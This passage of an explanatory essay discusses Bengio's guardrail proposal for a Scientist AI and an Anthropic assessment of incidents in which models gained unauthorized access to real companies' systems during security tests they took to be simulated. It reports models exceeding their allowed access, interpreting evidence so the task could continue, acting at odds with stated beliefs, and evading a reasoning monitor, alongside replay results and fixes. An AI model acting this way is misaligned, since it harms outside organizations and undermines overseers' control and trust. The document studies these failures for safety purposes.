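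Removing the person could turn the Scientist AI into part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, have other software act on the answers, and feed the new observations back in. An automated laboratory that ran every experiment the system recommended would work in much the same way.

Their remedy is a guardrail, a second copy of the Scientist AI that estimates the probability of harm and blocks an answer if the probability is too high. They add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international agreements.

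Experiments are an awkward case for such a guardrail, because agents run them to resolve uncertainty about their effects. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, and it assigns a 2% probability to a theory under which a proposed test would destroy the system. It will block the test, even if the test is the only way to find out that the theory is false. People would then have to find a safer test, accept the risk or remain uncertain.

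### Acting on real systems that seem simulated

An agent can do harm by experimenting if it is wrong about where it is acting. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, examined four incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet.

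The instructions were wrong about whether the surroundings were real, and the answer was a local fact that no training data could contain. One model, an internal research model, ran tests to find out, as a good experimenter should. It then concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. In its written reasoning, it treated 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system. When Anthropic showed a separate copy of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copy judged that 66% of it pointed to a real system. The model had obtained good evidence but interpreted it in a way that allowed the task to continue.

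Claude Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the system it was acting on was real. It described only about 1% of its evidence as a sign of a real system, although separate copies of the model classified 79% of the same evidence that way. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the system was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that possibility but did not significantly change its actions. It abandoned its original route every time only when told outright that the target was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to continue.

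A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned this.

These models had extensive training beyond reading text, so the incidents cannot show how a passively trained model would behave. But the incidents count against the idea that an agent is safer when it knows less about the effects of its actions, because accurate knowledge reduced the harm done by the research model. That model eventually recognized the name of a real company and stopped. It did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point, each up to ten actions long, but it stopped every time when Anthropic added a statement to its reasoning that the target was real.

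Anthropic warns, however, that a model's stated beliefs may not drive its behaviour. Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers about whether its actions could affect real people, and was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that its answer was private. Better information may not restrain a model whose reasoning is biased towards continuing.

The incidents also suggest that people can be slow to notice what an agent is doing. Anthropic found one January 2026 incident only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. One type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests.

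Simulation also complicated Anthropic's test of whether newer models would do the same. In a replica of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

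A simpler change had a clearer effect on the research model, whose original target had shut down partway through the task. In replays from that point, Anthropic gave the model a command for ending the task if its environment had failed, and promised there would be no penalty for using it. The model ended the task within four turns in every replay.
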